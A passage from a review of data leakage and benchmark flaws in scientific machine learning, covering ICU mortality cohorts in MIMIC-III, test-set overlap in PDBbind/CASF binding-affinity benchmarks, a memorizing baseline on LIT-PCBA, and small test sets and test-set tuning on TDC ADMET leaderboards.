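| B | 45 | 33 | went home | – | included |
| C, first admission | 62 | 60 | went home | included | included |
| C, a year later | 63 | 90 | died in the ICU | included | – |
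| D | 16 | 40 | went home | – | included |
| E | 81 | 50 | died in the ICU | included | included |
| F | 58 | 100 | died later on a ward | included | included |
| G | 74 | 300 | died in the ICU | included | – |
| H | 35 | 14 | went home | – | – |
| J | 66 | 72 | went home | included | included |

Each set of rules selects six stays, but only four stays are in both sets. Under the 48-hour rules, four of the six stays end with a death in hospital, a rate of 67% per stay. Under the 24-hour rules, only E dies in the ICU, a rate of 17%. Counting F's death on the ward would raise that to 33%. Both groups could describe their work as "mortality prediction in adults using MIMIC-III".

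The time of prediction also changes how hard the task is. E died at hour 50, so the first group's model uses readings up to two hours before death, while the second group's model must predict the death 26 hours ahead. Wang and colleagues criticise the 48-hour task for this reason. If a patient dies half an hour after the cut-off, the data may already show the staff's last attempts at treatment, and the model merely learns what the staff already know. Wang and colleagues consider this leakage and require a gap between the last reading and the outcome.

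Their own results show how much the choice of outcome affects the score. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.887 for death in the ICU and 0.856 for death in hospital, a difference of 0.031. The gap between the best and worst of their three models was smaller, at 0.010 for death in the ICU and 0.020 for death in hospital. A reader who compared scores across the two outcomes could easily conclude that one model was better when its outcome was just easier to predict.

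### Fixed tasks and shared code

Harutyunyan and colleagues published code that turns the raw MIMIC-III tables into four tasks: predicting death in hospital, death within the next 24 hours, the remaining length of stay, and which of 25 conditions a patient has. They also set aside a fixed test set of 5,070 patients, 15% of the total. By the time they finished the final version of their paper, eleven later papers had used at least part of the code. Groups that follow the benchmark exactly can compare their scores, which had rarely been possible before.

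However, the mortality test set has only 3,236 stays, with roughly 430 deaths. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that most differences between their models on this task were not significant. They ask users to consult the test data as rarely as possible, but anyone with access to MIMIC-III can build the test set with its labels, and nobody can track how often they use it.

MIMIC-Extract standardises less. It converts units, removes impossible values and produces a default cohort, but users can change the minimum age or length of stay with a single setting. This makes it useful for more questions, but two papers can both use it without sharing a cohort. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MIMIC-Extract, used an early version of its code with a different minimum stay.

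| Cohort | Minimum age | Repeat stays | Time in the ICU | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults in MIMIC-III | 16 | all kept | any | 53,423 stays |
| Harutyunyan and colleagues, mortality task | 18 | one per hospital admission | at least 48 hours | 21,139 stays |
| Wang and colleagues, default | 15 | first stay only | 12 hours to 10 days | 34,472 patients |
| Nestor and colleagues | over 15 | first stay only | at least 36 hours | 21,877 patients |

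Shared code also lets others check a paper's description. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that they removed extreme outliers, but Wang and colleagues found a note in the public code that outlier detection was disabled in the version they examined, which readers could not have discovered from the paper alone.

Many researchers still select their own patients. *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units* (2025) starts from 17,294 stays in MIMIC-III and ends with a text cohort of 442 patients. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) rejects the usual exclusions as arbitrary and keeps newborns in its cohort of 20,000 stays. Exactly 2,000 of these stays were followed by readmission within 30 days. The paper calls this the natural ratio, but such a round figure looks more like the result of sampling.

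### What the benchmarks froze

Studies that use a fixed task inherit its makers' choices, including some the makers could not avoid. The 25 conditions in Harutyunyan and colleagues' benchmark come from billing codes, which do not show when a doctor made the diagnosis. The models therefore identify the conditions from data on the whole stay, rather than predicting them in advance. Wang and colleagues left this task out because they think the codes reflect how the hospital billed for patients more than how it treated them.

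The benchmarks also reflect only one hospital's practice from 2001 to 2012, with the years mixed together. To protect privacy, MIMIC-III's creators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. Ordinary users therefore cannot train a model on earlier patients and test it on later ones, as a hospital would have to do.

Nestor and colleagues obtained special permission to see the true years. The hospital had replaced its CareVue record system with MetaVision in 2008, which changed the codes for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to 220045. A random forest using the raw codes as inputs, with the years mixed at random, predicted death in the ICU with an AUC of 0.82. When they trained it only on past years and tested it on the following year, the average AUC fell to 0.76, and the worst year was 0.29 below the first.

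Nestor and colleagues avoided most of the loss in performance by grouping the 181 raw codes into 68 clinical measurements, so that both codes for heart rate counted as one measurement. The random forest then scored 0.86 with mixed years and 0.85 over time, and its largest drop was 0.06. The 17 measurements in the benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues already combine codes in this way, so the drop of 0.29 does not estimate that benchmark's error. With grouped codes, models trained on a single year also did about as well as models trained on ten times as much data. Nestor and colleagues conclude that the field should move to harder tasks.

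### Newer records and other hospitals

MIMIC-IV covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2019. It places each patient's admission within a three-year range so that anyone can study changes over time, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023). The version they describe has 73,181 ICU stays, while *M3*, a paper on a tool for searching the database, gives 94,458 for the current release. Readers therefore can't tell which data a paper used if it names only "MIMIC-IV". MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV also overlap, so a model trained on the older database and tested on the newer one may be tested on patients from its training data. For deaths after discharge, MIMIC-III uses a national file, while MIMIC-IV uses mainly hospital and Massachusetts state records.

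The extraction tools also needed replacing, because MIMIC-Extract works only with MIMIC-III (*Benchmarking with MIMIC-IV, an irregular, spare clinical time series dataset*, 2024). Other groups built benchmarks from other hospitals' records. *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (2019) uses data on 73,718 patients from 208 US hospitals. In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021), Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues worked with clinicians to define tasks for a Swiss database.

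Separate benchmarks do not make hospitals comparable, because "heart rate" or "ventilated" may mean something different in each database. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2021) wrote *ricu*, software that applies one set of definitions to four databases from the US and Europe, with 319,402 ICU admissions. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (2023) builds on *ricu* and covers five databases. Its experiments show that the choice of dataset, cohort and data preparation often affects the score more than the type of model does.

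*SurvBench* (2025) offers a similar tool for predicting when an event will happen. Its four databases all come from the United States or Switzerland, so it can't test how models perform in poorer countries. Results produced with a shared tool are also still hard to compare with results produced without it. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) uses the framework of *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* and reports lower scores for predicting mortality than similar studies, but differences in cohorts and data preparation make it hard to tell whether its models are worse.

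In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 MIMIC-III patients from the MetaVision years and tested them, unchanged, on 21,682 later patients at the same Boston hospital and 43,878 patients at 204 other US hospitals. A model that used changes in each patient's measurements over 48 hours had an AUC of 0.870 at the Boston hospital and 0.819 at the others. It kept much of its accuracy, but testing only in Boston would have overestimated its performance at other hospitals.

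Pike then added information on when and how often staff took each measurement. This can improve predictions because staff tend to check patients more often when they are worried about them, but it also reflects local habits. The AUC rose to 0.876 in Boston and fell to 0.818 elsewhere. When Pike instead trained the models on patients from many hospitals, the same information improved predictions in Boston too, even with only 7,762 training patients. The variety of hospitals in the training data may therefore matter more than the number of patients.

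Other studies find that performance depends on the hospital. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, a meta-analysis, found higher AUCs in single-hospital studies than in multi-hospital ones, though the studies differed in many other ways. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared data from MIMIC-IV and a European university hospital and found that simpler models, such as logistic regression, transferred more reliably than complex ones. In Pike's tests, however, logistic regression got worse as the number of inputs grew, so using a simple type of model does not guarantee reliable transfer.

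Three Dutch hospitals already use a model of readmission risk in daily care. According to *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, each hospital's version is trained on that hospital's own records, because models often perform poorly at other hospitals. Training a separate version for each hospital is slow and expensive, and smaller hospitals may not have enough patients to do it.

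## PDBbind and CASF: test complexes that resemble the training data

PDBbind is a database of proteins with small molecules attached, together with measurements of how tightly the two bind. Researchers train programs on it to predict binding strength, and most test them on the same 285 structures, known as CASF-2016. This avoids the main problem with MIMIC-III, where each group chose its own patients. But about half of the test structures have a close match in the training data, so a program can score well partly by relying on similar training examples.

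### Binding affinity and the database

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Chemists call the small molecule the ligand, the attached pair a complex, and the strength of the attachment the binding affinity. A common measure of affinity is the dissociation constant, *K*<sub>d</sub>, the concentration of ligand at which half of the protein molecules have a ligand attached. Tighter binding means a lower constant. Because the values span many orders of magnitude, researchers usually predict p*K* = −log<sub>10</sub> *K*. A constant of one micromolar gives a p*K* of 6, one nanomolar gives 9, and each extra unit means binding that is ten times tighter.

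A scoring function is a program that estimates affinity, usually from the complex's three-dimensional structure. Drug developers use scoring functions to choose which candidate molecules to test in the laboratory. Classical ones add up a few terms for physical interactions, such as hydrogen bonds. AutoDock Vina, a widely used example, has six adjustable weights. Machine-learning scoring functions can have a million or more, so they can memorize far more of their training data.

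PDBbind takes its structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and keeps those with a published affinity. The 2020 version has 19,443 complexes. Of these, 5,316 form the "refined set", which passed stricter checks on the structure and the measurement, and the rest form the "general set". The database's curators also drew a small "core set" from the refined set for testing.

### How the test became routine

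*Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* (Meli, Morris and Biggin, 2022) describes how the makers of the Comparative Assessment of Scoring Functions (CASF) chose its test complexes. They grouped complexes in the refined set whose proteins had more than 90% similarity in amino acid sequence. For the first version, they kept the 65 groups with at least four complexes and took three from each, for a total of 195: the weakest binder, the strongest and one near the middle. CASF-2016 has five complexes from each of 57 groups.

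This procedure guaranteed an overlap, because if a group has at least four complexes and three go into the test set, at least one complex with nearly the same protein remains in the refined set. That did little harm at first, because the assessment mostly compared classical scoring functions, which have too few weights to memorize individual complexes. According to *Deep Learning in Virtual Screening*, the CASF team tested well-known programs itself and published the results. It measured how well each program predicted affinity, ranked the ligands of one protein, found the correct position of a ligand, and picked out the molecules that bind. Most machine-learning papers emphasize affinity prediction, which CASF measures by the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured affinity. The correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear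 relationship.

Developers of machine-learning methods then adopted the test set and trained on the rest of PDBbind. To stay consistent with an earlier comparison of sixteen scoring functions, *BgN-Score and BsN-Score* (2015) removed the 195 test complexes from a refined set of 1,300 and trained on the other 1,105, which it called "completely disjoint" from the test set. The two sets shared no complexes, but they did share proteins. *A Geometric Graph-Based Deep Learning Model for Drug-Target Affinity Prediction* (2025) also removed the test complexes from its training data "to avoid data leakage", as did *TopoLIA* (October 2026).

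*Structural Knowledge Is What Matters in Protein–Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction*, from June 2026, defends training on PDBbind 2016 and testing on CASF-2016, arguing that this puts every method under identical and reproducible conditions. This is a fair point about comparability, but it doesn't show whether the score predicts performance on new complexes.

Methods compared on CASF are not always tested on the same complexes or trained on the same data either. *Prediction of protein–ligand binding affinity via deep learning models* explains that CASF-2016 has 285 complexes and the PDBbind 2016 core set has 290, with 284 in both. Many authors treat the two sets as the same. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANET v2.0*, list 24 methods in one table of CASF scores, but their notes show that two of the scores come from 290 complexes, one from 262, and one from 152 complexes of the older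 CASF-2013. The training sets in the table range from 3,767 complexes to more than 350,000.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers had warned about the overlap for years. In 2010, Kramer and Gedeck recommended holding out whole groups of proteins when testing scoring functions. The most detailed study of CASF came out in October 2025. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, cite the paper that introduced CASF-2016 among the earlier warnings. They compared every CASF complex with every PDBbind complex in four respects:

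- the shape of the protein, using the TM score, which runs from 0 to 1 for identical structures
- the chemical similarity of the ligands, using the Tanimoto score *T*, which also runs from 0 to 1
- the position of the ligand, using the typical distance *d* in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) between the atoms of the two ligands once the proteins are aligned
- the measured affinity

Comparing shapes finds matches that a comparison of sequences would miss. One test protein shares only 53% of its sequence with a training protein, but their binding pockets are identical. Graber and colleagues removed a training complex if it met all three of these conditions for any test complex:

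$$\text{TM}>0.8,\qquad T+(1-d)>0.8,\qquad |\Delta \text{p}K|\le 1$$

They also removed any training complex, whatever its protein, that had nearly the same ligand as a test complex (*T* above 0.9) and an affinity within one unit of that complex's. Here is how the rules apply to four invented training complexes, each compared with the same test complex.

| Complex | TM score | *T* | *d* | Difference in p*K* | Decision |
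|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | remove, since 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | keep, since 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 | – | 0.4 | remove, nearly the same ligand |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 2.5 | keep, affinity too different |

Graber and colleagues keep cases like D because they show how a small chemical change can greatly alter affinity. As a result, the filter removes close matches that would give a memorizing program the right answer but keeps those that would give it a wrong one. Memorization may therefore look less useful on the filtered data than it would be on a fresh sample of complexes.

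The filter found nearly 600 close matches, involving 49% of the CASF complexes. Eliminating these matches required removing only 711 training complexes, about 4% of the total. Graber and colleagues also found that almost half of the training complexes closely resembled others in the training set, so they removed another 1,451 to reduce this repetition. They call the resulting dataset PDBbind CleanSplit.

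### Predicting by lookup

To test how well memorization alone could predict affinity, Graber and colleagues wrote a program that involves no learning. For each test complex, it averages the affinities of the five most similar training complexes. A second version compares only the ligands. The table gives the correlation on CASF-2016, with the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error in p*K* units, in brackets.

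| Lookup by | Original training data | CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole complex | 0.716 (1.517) | 0.653 (1.648) |
| Ligand only | 0.707 (1.539) | 0.625 (1.711) |

Gao and colleagues list 0.604 for AutoDock Vina and 0.631 for X-Score, another classical scoring function. A lookup that ignores the protein therefore beats programs that model how the ligand and protein interact. The whole-complex lookup has a higher correlation than either classical program even on CleanSplit, although Graber and colleagues describe the fall there as dramatic. Part of the reason may be that larger molecules tend to bind more tightly, so a ligand's size alone helps predict how tightly it binds, whichever protein is involved.

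Graber and colleagues also built a model, GEMS, a graph network that covers the ligand and the nearby parts of the protein. When they trained it on the original data with all protein information removed, its error was still only 1.424, lower than that of several published models that used the protein. When they trained this ligand-only version on CleanSplit, the error rose to 1.572.

### Retraining the published models

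Graber and colleagues then tried to retrain the leading published models on CleanSplit. They succeeded with two but could not retrain most of them. Some of the rest had no public code. Others had code that could only make predictions, lacked training instructions, or relied on data that nobody else could obtain.

Pafnucy, a 2018 model, treats the complex as a three-dimensional image. Its published error was 1.42. Retrained on the larger 2020 version of PDBbind, it reached 1.046, the best result that Graber and colleagues knew of on the complete CASF-2016 set. It lost that lead when it was trained on CleanSplit, which leaves out close matches to the test complexes. Its error rose to 1.484, with a correlation of 0.746.

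The performance of GenScore, a graph-based model from 2023, fell much less, with a correlation of 0.780 on CleanSplit. Graber and colleagues conclude that leakage largely explains the performance of existing models, but they tested only two, and the result is clear for only one. The size of the effect has to be measured for each model and dataset. In a brain-tumour benchmark discussed later, for example, leaked images left the score unchanged.

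GEMS did best on CleanSplit, with a correlation of 0.803 and an error of 1.308, but its developers also designed the split. The first version of GEMS scored much lower on CASF when trained on CleanSplit. Its score recovered only after they made what they call "substantial architectural optimizations" and added information from language models trained on proteins and molecules. They chose the final version by its validation score, but they evidently saw CASF scores during development. Pafnucy and GenScore had no such tuning for the new data.

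Stronger evidence that the cleaning itself helps comes from the 144 CASF complexes that never had a close match in PDBbind. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on the original data and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit, although CleanSplit is smaller. Removing training complexes that resemble other test complexes can hardly explain this improvement. It probably came from reducing repetition within the training data, which makes a model less likely to concentrate on a few overrepresented families of complexes.

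### Three ways to repair the split

CleanSplit keeps the familiar test set and changes the training data. Other researchers have chosen a new test set as well.

*Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) divides the whole database again so that no training protein shares more than half of its sequence with a validation or test protein. It also removes ligands that form a permanent chemical bond with the protein, structures with atoms impossibly close together, and some other doubtful cases. *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (Buhmann, Haddadin and colleagues, 2024), from the drug-discovery company Exscientia, proposes a stricter split called Low-Sim. This split sets aside eight proteins and removes from the remaining data every complex whose protein or ligand has a similarity above 0.5 to any of those proteins or their ligands.

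| Split | Training complexes | Test complexes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | about 18,600 | 285 | close matches for half of the test set |
| CleanSplit | about 16,500 | same 285 | other complexes of the test proteins remain |
| Leak Proof PDBBind | 11,513 | 4,860 | nearly identical ligands allowed |
| Low-Sim, strictest version | 11,022 | 1,857 | only eight proteins, all heavily studied |

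Leak Proof PDBBind allows a ligand similarity of up to 0.99. Li and colleagues chose this limit because a model can learn something useful from seeing similar ligands bind to different proteins. But the limit still lets a model take the shortcut of recognizing the ligand, which CleanSplit tries to prevent.

Buhmann and colleagues used UniProt identifiers to check how often earlier splits put the same protein in both the training and test sets. In the usual CASF split, 281 of 282 test structures shared a protein with the training set. In Leak Proof PDBBind, 3,526 of 4,751 did, which is surprising given its limit on sequence similarity. This count probably overstates the problem, because their "training" set seems to include the validation set, whose proteins may share up to 90% of their sequence with those in the test set. Their set has 12,923 structures, more than the 11,513 in Li and colleagues'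 training set.

The *Addendum* (2026) to a paper on DataSAIL, a program that splits datasets to reduce leakage, gives a more favourable view of Leak Proof PDBBind. Leak Proof PDBBind scores 0.448 and DataSAIL's own best split 0.428, on a scale where lower is better. Splits that separate only the proteins or only the ligands do worse, at 0.545 and 0.633 respectively. DataSAIL tries to minimize this score, so its slightly better result is unsurprising, but the figures do support controlling for both proteins and ligands.

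Each repair makes new scores incomparable with old ones. In *GRIPHIN*, Rose, Seidel and Langer (2026) report that one model design had a correlation of 0.80 on the usual split, 0.76 on CleanSplit and 0.50 on Leak Proof PDBBind. The drop from 0.80 to 0.50 can't be attributed to removing leakage alone, because Leak Proof PDBBind uses different test complexes, with different ligands and a different mix of affinities. CleanSplit scores are easier to misread because the test set keeps its name. Gao and colleagues list a correlation of 0.773 for GenScore trained on the usual data, slightly below the 0.780 that Graber and colleagues obtained on CleanSplit. From those two figures alone, a reader would conclude that removing the leakage had helped GenScore, but Graber and colleagues' own before-and-after comparison showed a fall.

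Training on one split and testing on another can put some of the test complexes themselves in the training set, which is worse than having similar ones there. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HonestAffinity*, trained models on Leak Proof PDBBind and also tested them on CASF-2016. Li and colleagues had redistributed the CASF complexes along with all the others, so 124 of the 285 were in the training set. Wei and colleagues knew this and reported a separate score for the other 161.

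An author who wants both a cleaner test and a comparison with earlier work can run both the old and new tests, as Wei and colleagues recommend. The author must also run the baselines on both tests, which requires training code that Graber and colleagues often could not find.

### Which rankings changed

Li and colleagues retrained four scoring functions on their new split. Before retraining, DeepDTA was the most accurate on the new test set, with an error of 1.34 kilocalories per mole, a unit of binding energy. DeepDTA is a neural network that uses the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula but not the three-dimensional structure, and its original training data included many of the test complexes. After retraining, its error rose to 2.29, behind two methods that use the structure, RF-Score (a random forest from 2010) at 2.10 and the graph network IGN at 2.16. AutoDock Vina,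 which has only six weights and so could not have memorized the complexes, improved from 2.85 to 2.56.

The retrained versions also did better on 115 complexes from after 2020, which were not in PDBbind. IGN's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.54, RF-Score's from 0.36 to 0.51, and DeepDTA's only from 0.18 to 0.26. Li and colleagues credit the new split, but they also trained on cleaner data, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

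Wei and colleagues repeated the exercise with five models published between 2018 and 2025. The table shows the models' correlations, and its last column uses the 1,348 test complexes with the most reliable structures and measurements. Li and colleagues defined this group by the quality of the data, although Wei and colleagues describe it as the one with the strictest limit on similarity.

| Model | CASF-2016, all 285 | CASF-2016, 161 not in training | Leak Proof PDBBind, most reliable data |
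|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDTA (2018) | 0.686 | 0.586 | 0.483 |
| Pafnucy (2018) | 0.658 | 0.626 | 0.475 |
| DeepDTAF (2021) | 0.727 | 0.638 | 0.480 |
| DEAttentionDTA (2024) | 0.697 | 0.618 | 0.456 |
| DeepBindAffinity (2025) | 0.705 | 0.600 | 0.453 |

The two oldest models come last in the first column, and the two newest in the third. But the scores in the third column differ by only 0.03, and the standard deviation between training runs was 0.014 to 0.050. The results give no reason to think the newer models are better on unfamiliar proteins, and they don't show that the older ones are.

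A firmer result is that adding information from ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, raised the correlation of Wei and colleagues' own model on CASF-2016 from 0.713 to 0.747 but lowered it on the Leak Proof data in the last column from 0.497 to 0.433. A statistical test supported that loss. Graber and colleagues found the opposite on CleanSplit, where language-model information helped GEMS. The two results could both be right, because CleanSplit keeps most related proteins in the training data and Leak Proof PDBBind removes them. Wei and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 helps a model recognize the protein's family, which is useful only if the training data contain that family.

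The same distinction may explain the conflicting evidence about GenScore. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), whose authors include David Graber, retrained GenScore and GEMS on CleanSplit. They scored almost the same on CASF-2016, at 0.807 and 0.815, but on the CASF complexes that never had a close match, GenScore fell to 0.737 while GEMS reached 0.828. The study then removed one group of similar binding pockets at a time from training and tested the models on that group. Across seven groups, GEMS had an average correlation of 0.470. GenScore did best on two of the groups but had a correlation of only 0.047 on another.

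Leakage does not explain all of this fall. A single group of similar pockets usually covers a narrower range of affinities than CASF does, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. The change in the models' order is still informative. A version of GEMS with extra information from ATOMICA, a model trained on about two million molecular structures, scored slightly lower than plain GEMS on CASF-2016 (0.808 against 0.815) but higher on average on the unseen groups (0.498 against 0.470), so a developer who looked only at CASF would have discarded it. Further training on 25 complexes from the missing group raised this version's average to 0.550, so a laboratory with a few measurements of its own can recover some of the loss.

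Gao and colleagues, whose group also ran CASF-2016, tested several models on complexes added to PDBbind more recently. All the models did worse on these than on CASF. On CASF-2016, GenScore had appeared far better at predicting affinity than RTMScore, the model it updates, scoring 0.773 against 0.507. Its advantage was no longer significant on the newer complexes, and Gao and colleagues suspect that similarity between training and test data had produced the earlier gain. RF-Score, by contrast, still performed surprisingly well.

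Their own model, PLANET v2.0, came first with a correlation of 0.696, down from 0.848 on CASF-2016. They describe their training as the strictest of the methods they compare, since they removed 400 complexes that resembled the test set in both protein and ligand. But they removed a complex only if its protein shared at least 90% of its sequence with a test protein and its ligand had a similarity above 0.9, which is a much looser rule than CleanSplit's. The number of complexes also varied between models, because some programs could not process every structure.

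Some rankings stay the same across test sets. T-Alpha, a large model that combines several descriptions of the complex, has the highest correlation in Rose and colleagues' comparison on CASF-2016, at 0.87. It also ranks first on Leak Proof PDBBind, at 0.55, and on Li and colleagues' post-2020 complexes, at 0.68. Its lead is smaller on Leak Proof PDBBind than on CASF, but leakage alone cannot explain why it ranks first on all three.

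The evidence that older models beat newer ones is also easy to exaggerate. Graber and colleagues did not retrain graphDelta, a model from 2020, on CleanSplit. Their table lists its published score, which came from training on the original data. But *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that graphDelta came second after training on CleanSplit, ahead of newer methods.

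### LIT-PCBA and the memorizing baseline

LIT-PCBA tests a related task, virtual screening, in which a program searches a large collection of molecules for the few that act on a given protein. It was released in 2020 to replace earlier benchmarks on which programs could succeed by exploiting chemical quirks. Its 15 sets of molecules, each for one protein target, draw on laboratory results in the public database PubChem. Each set has a training part, a validation part that most researchers use as the test set, and "query" ligands, which are known binders from crystal structures that a program can use as examples.

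The usual score is the enrichment factor at 1%. A program ranks all the molecules, and the factor is the number of active molecules in the top 1% divided by the number expected there in a random order. If a target has 24 active molecules and one of them is in the top 1%, the factor is about 4.2.

*Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025), by Huang, Knight and Naprienko of the company SieveStack, argues that the benchmark is "fundamentally compromised". They found 2,491 inactive molecules that appear in both the training and validation data if one ignores the arrangement of atoms in space. For one target, they also counted 323 pairs of similar active molecules with one molecule in the training data and the other in the validation data. The duplicates are a small share of the roughly 656,000 inactive entries in the validation data, so the similar active molecules are probably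 the more serious problem.

Huang and colleagues' main evidence is a baseline with no learned parameters, which scores each test molecule by its highest similarity to any active training molecule. They tested it against two versions of CHEESE, a deep-learning system that compares molecules by their three-dimensional properties.

| Method | Median enrichment | Mean enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing baseline | 4.15 | 4.35 |
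| CHEESE, EspSim version | 4.15 | 4.66 |
| CHEESE, ShapeSim version | 4.15 | 5.21 |
| Simple similarity to query ligands only | 1.30 | 2.34 |
| Average of similarity to training actives and queries | 4.33 | 5.83 |

The baseline matches CHEESE on the median but not on the mean. The exact tie is partly a coincidence, because the median of the 15 scores for all three methods comes from the target mTORC1, where each method ranked one of the 24 active molecules in the top 1%. Five of the targets have fewer than ten active molecules in the validation data, so a single molecule can change a score greatly. Small test sets also affect the drug-property leaderboards discussed in the next section.

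The comparison also gives the methods different information. According to Huang and colleagues, CHEESE searches with the query ligands, while the baseline uses all the active training molecules (4,020 for the largest target). With only the query ligands, the baseline did much worse than CHEESE, so the audit does not show that CHEESE memorized anything. But it does show that comparing molecules with known active ones, a technique chemists have long used, is enough to reach scores that papers had presented as the state of the art. A new model that trains on LIT-PCBA should have to beat that baseline.

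Huang and colleagues published their code, so others can check the result. Within months, *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* cited the audit as evidence that LIT-PCBA still has duplication and leakage. But in January 2026, Gao and colleagues chose LIT-PCBA for their screening test because its makers had designed it to be unbiased.

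## Drug-property leaderboards: data errors and small test sets

A molecule that binds tightly to the right protein can still fail as a drug, because the gut does not absorb it, the liver destroys it within minutes or it disturbs the heartbeat. Drug developers group the properties behind such failures under the acronym ADMET:

- absorption, such as how much of the drug passes through the gut wall into the blood
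- distribution, such as whether it crosses from the blood into the brain
- metabolism, or how the body's enzymes break it down
- excretion, or how fast the body gets rid of it
- toxicity, such as damage to the liver

*An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) attributes up to half of all failures in drug development to these properties. Measuring them is slow and expensive, so chemists want programs that predict them from a molecule's structure.

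The best-known public rankings of such programs are the 22 ADMET leaderboards of Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC), one of the collections that redistributed Tox21. Each leaderboard covers one property, and the program answers a yes-or-no question in thirteen of them and predicts a number in the other nine. The datasets are small. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, cleaned all 22, which left 475 to 13,094 compounds in each. TDC uses a scaffold split to set aside 20% of each dataset as a fixed test set, so the smallest test sets have only about 100 molecules.

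Anyone can download the test molecules and their measured results. Under TDC's *Leaderboard Guidelines*, entrants score their own models and submit the results through an online form. They must run each model at least five times, changing the random seed and the split of the remaining data into training and validation sets each time, and report the average and spread of the scores. Every run uses the same test set, so the spread doesn't show how much the scores would vary with different test molecules.

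Researchers still use these rankings to support new methods. *Suiren-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model achieved the best result on 8 of 18 TDC metrics, and *ADMET-EvO* (2026) presents an AI agent that came first on a combined score over all 22 properties.

### The best of a hundred equal models

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their developers test them on the same 132 molecules. (The number is only an illustration, but it is typical of a small ADMET test set.) The standard error of each score is

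$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{132}}\approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. If the models make their mistakes independently, their scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The highest of 100 draws from that distribution lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top model should therefore score about 9 points too high and appear to be 89% accurate, although it is no better than the other 99.

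The table repeats the calculation for other test sets, with all figures in percentage points. The rows for 95 and 2,600 molecules correspond to the smallest and largest of the cleaned TDC datasets, and 50,000 images is the scale of a large computer-vision benchmark.

| Test cases | Standard error of one score | Excess of the best of 100, independent errors | Excess if errors have a correlation of 0.75 |
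|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4.1 | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| 132 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 2,600 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The last column is more realistic, because models tend to get the same molecules wrong. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would differ on about 42 of the 132 molecules, with one right and the other wrong. At a correlation of 0.75, they would differ on only about 11, so luck would separate their scores by much less. A correlation of *ρ* multiplies the winner's excess by √(1 − *ρ*), whatever the size of the test set. The standard error of each score does not shrink. An easy set of molecules would still raise all the scores together, which would not affect the ranking but would mislead anyone who compares them with scores from a different test set.

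Accuracy stands in here for TDC's actual metrics because its standard error is simple to calculate. The yes-or-no leaderboards mostly use AUC or a related measure based on precision. The standard error of an AUC depends on how many active and inactive molecules the test set has. For an AUC of 0.80 on 132 molecules, a common formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 if half are active and about 0.08 if one in ten is.

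One hundred attempts is plausible. In November 2025, the leaderboards for absorption in the gut and entry into the brain listed 25 models each, and the team behind any of them may have tried dozens of versions before submitting one. But versions of the same model make very similar mistakes, so luck raises the best score among 100 versions much less than it would among 100 unrelated models.

### One model tuned on the test set

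Koleiev and colleagues measured how far deliberate test-set tuning could raise a model on the real leaderboards. They used LightGBM, a fast program for gradient boosting, and chose which chemical descriptions of a molecule to give it and which settings to use. For the honest version, they made these choices by five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They divided the data into five parts, trained on four and scored on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for scoring once. For the other version, they made the same choices using the public test set. The table shows some of the results.

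| Property | Metric | Honest score (rank) | Test-tuned score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to DNA (AMES) | AUC | 0.842 (10) | 0.872 (1) |
| Breakdown by liver microsomes | rank correlation | 0.554 (14) | 0.631 (1) |
| Liver injury | AUC | 0.860 (16) | 0.942 (2) |
| Blocking of a heart channel (hERG) | AUC | 0.803 (11) | 0.850 (6) |
| Spread through the body's tissues | rank correlation | 0.495 (11) | 0.491 (13) |
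| Share that reaches the bloodstream | AUC | 0.674 (21) | 0.715 (21) |

The test-tuned model reached the top three on 10 of the 22 leaderboards and came first on five. The model not tuned on the test set reached the top three on only two. Even that count may be slightly too high, because Koleiev and colleagues built as many as three versions of the model for each property and counted the one with the best leaderboard rank, which is a mild form of selection on the test set.

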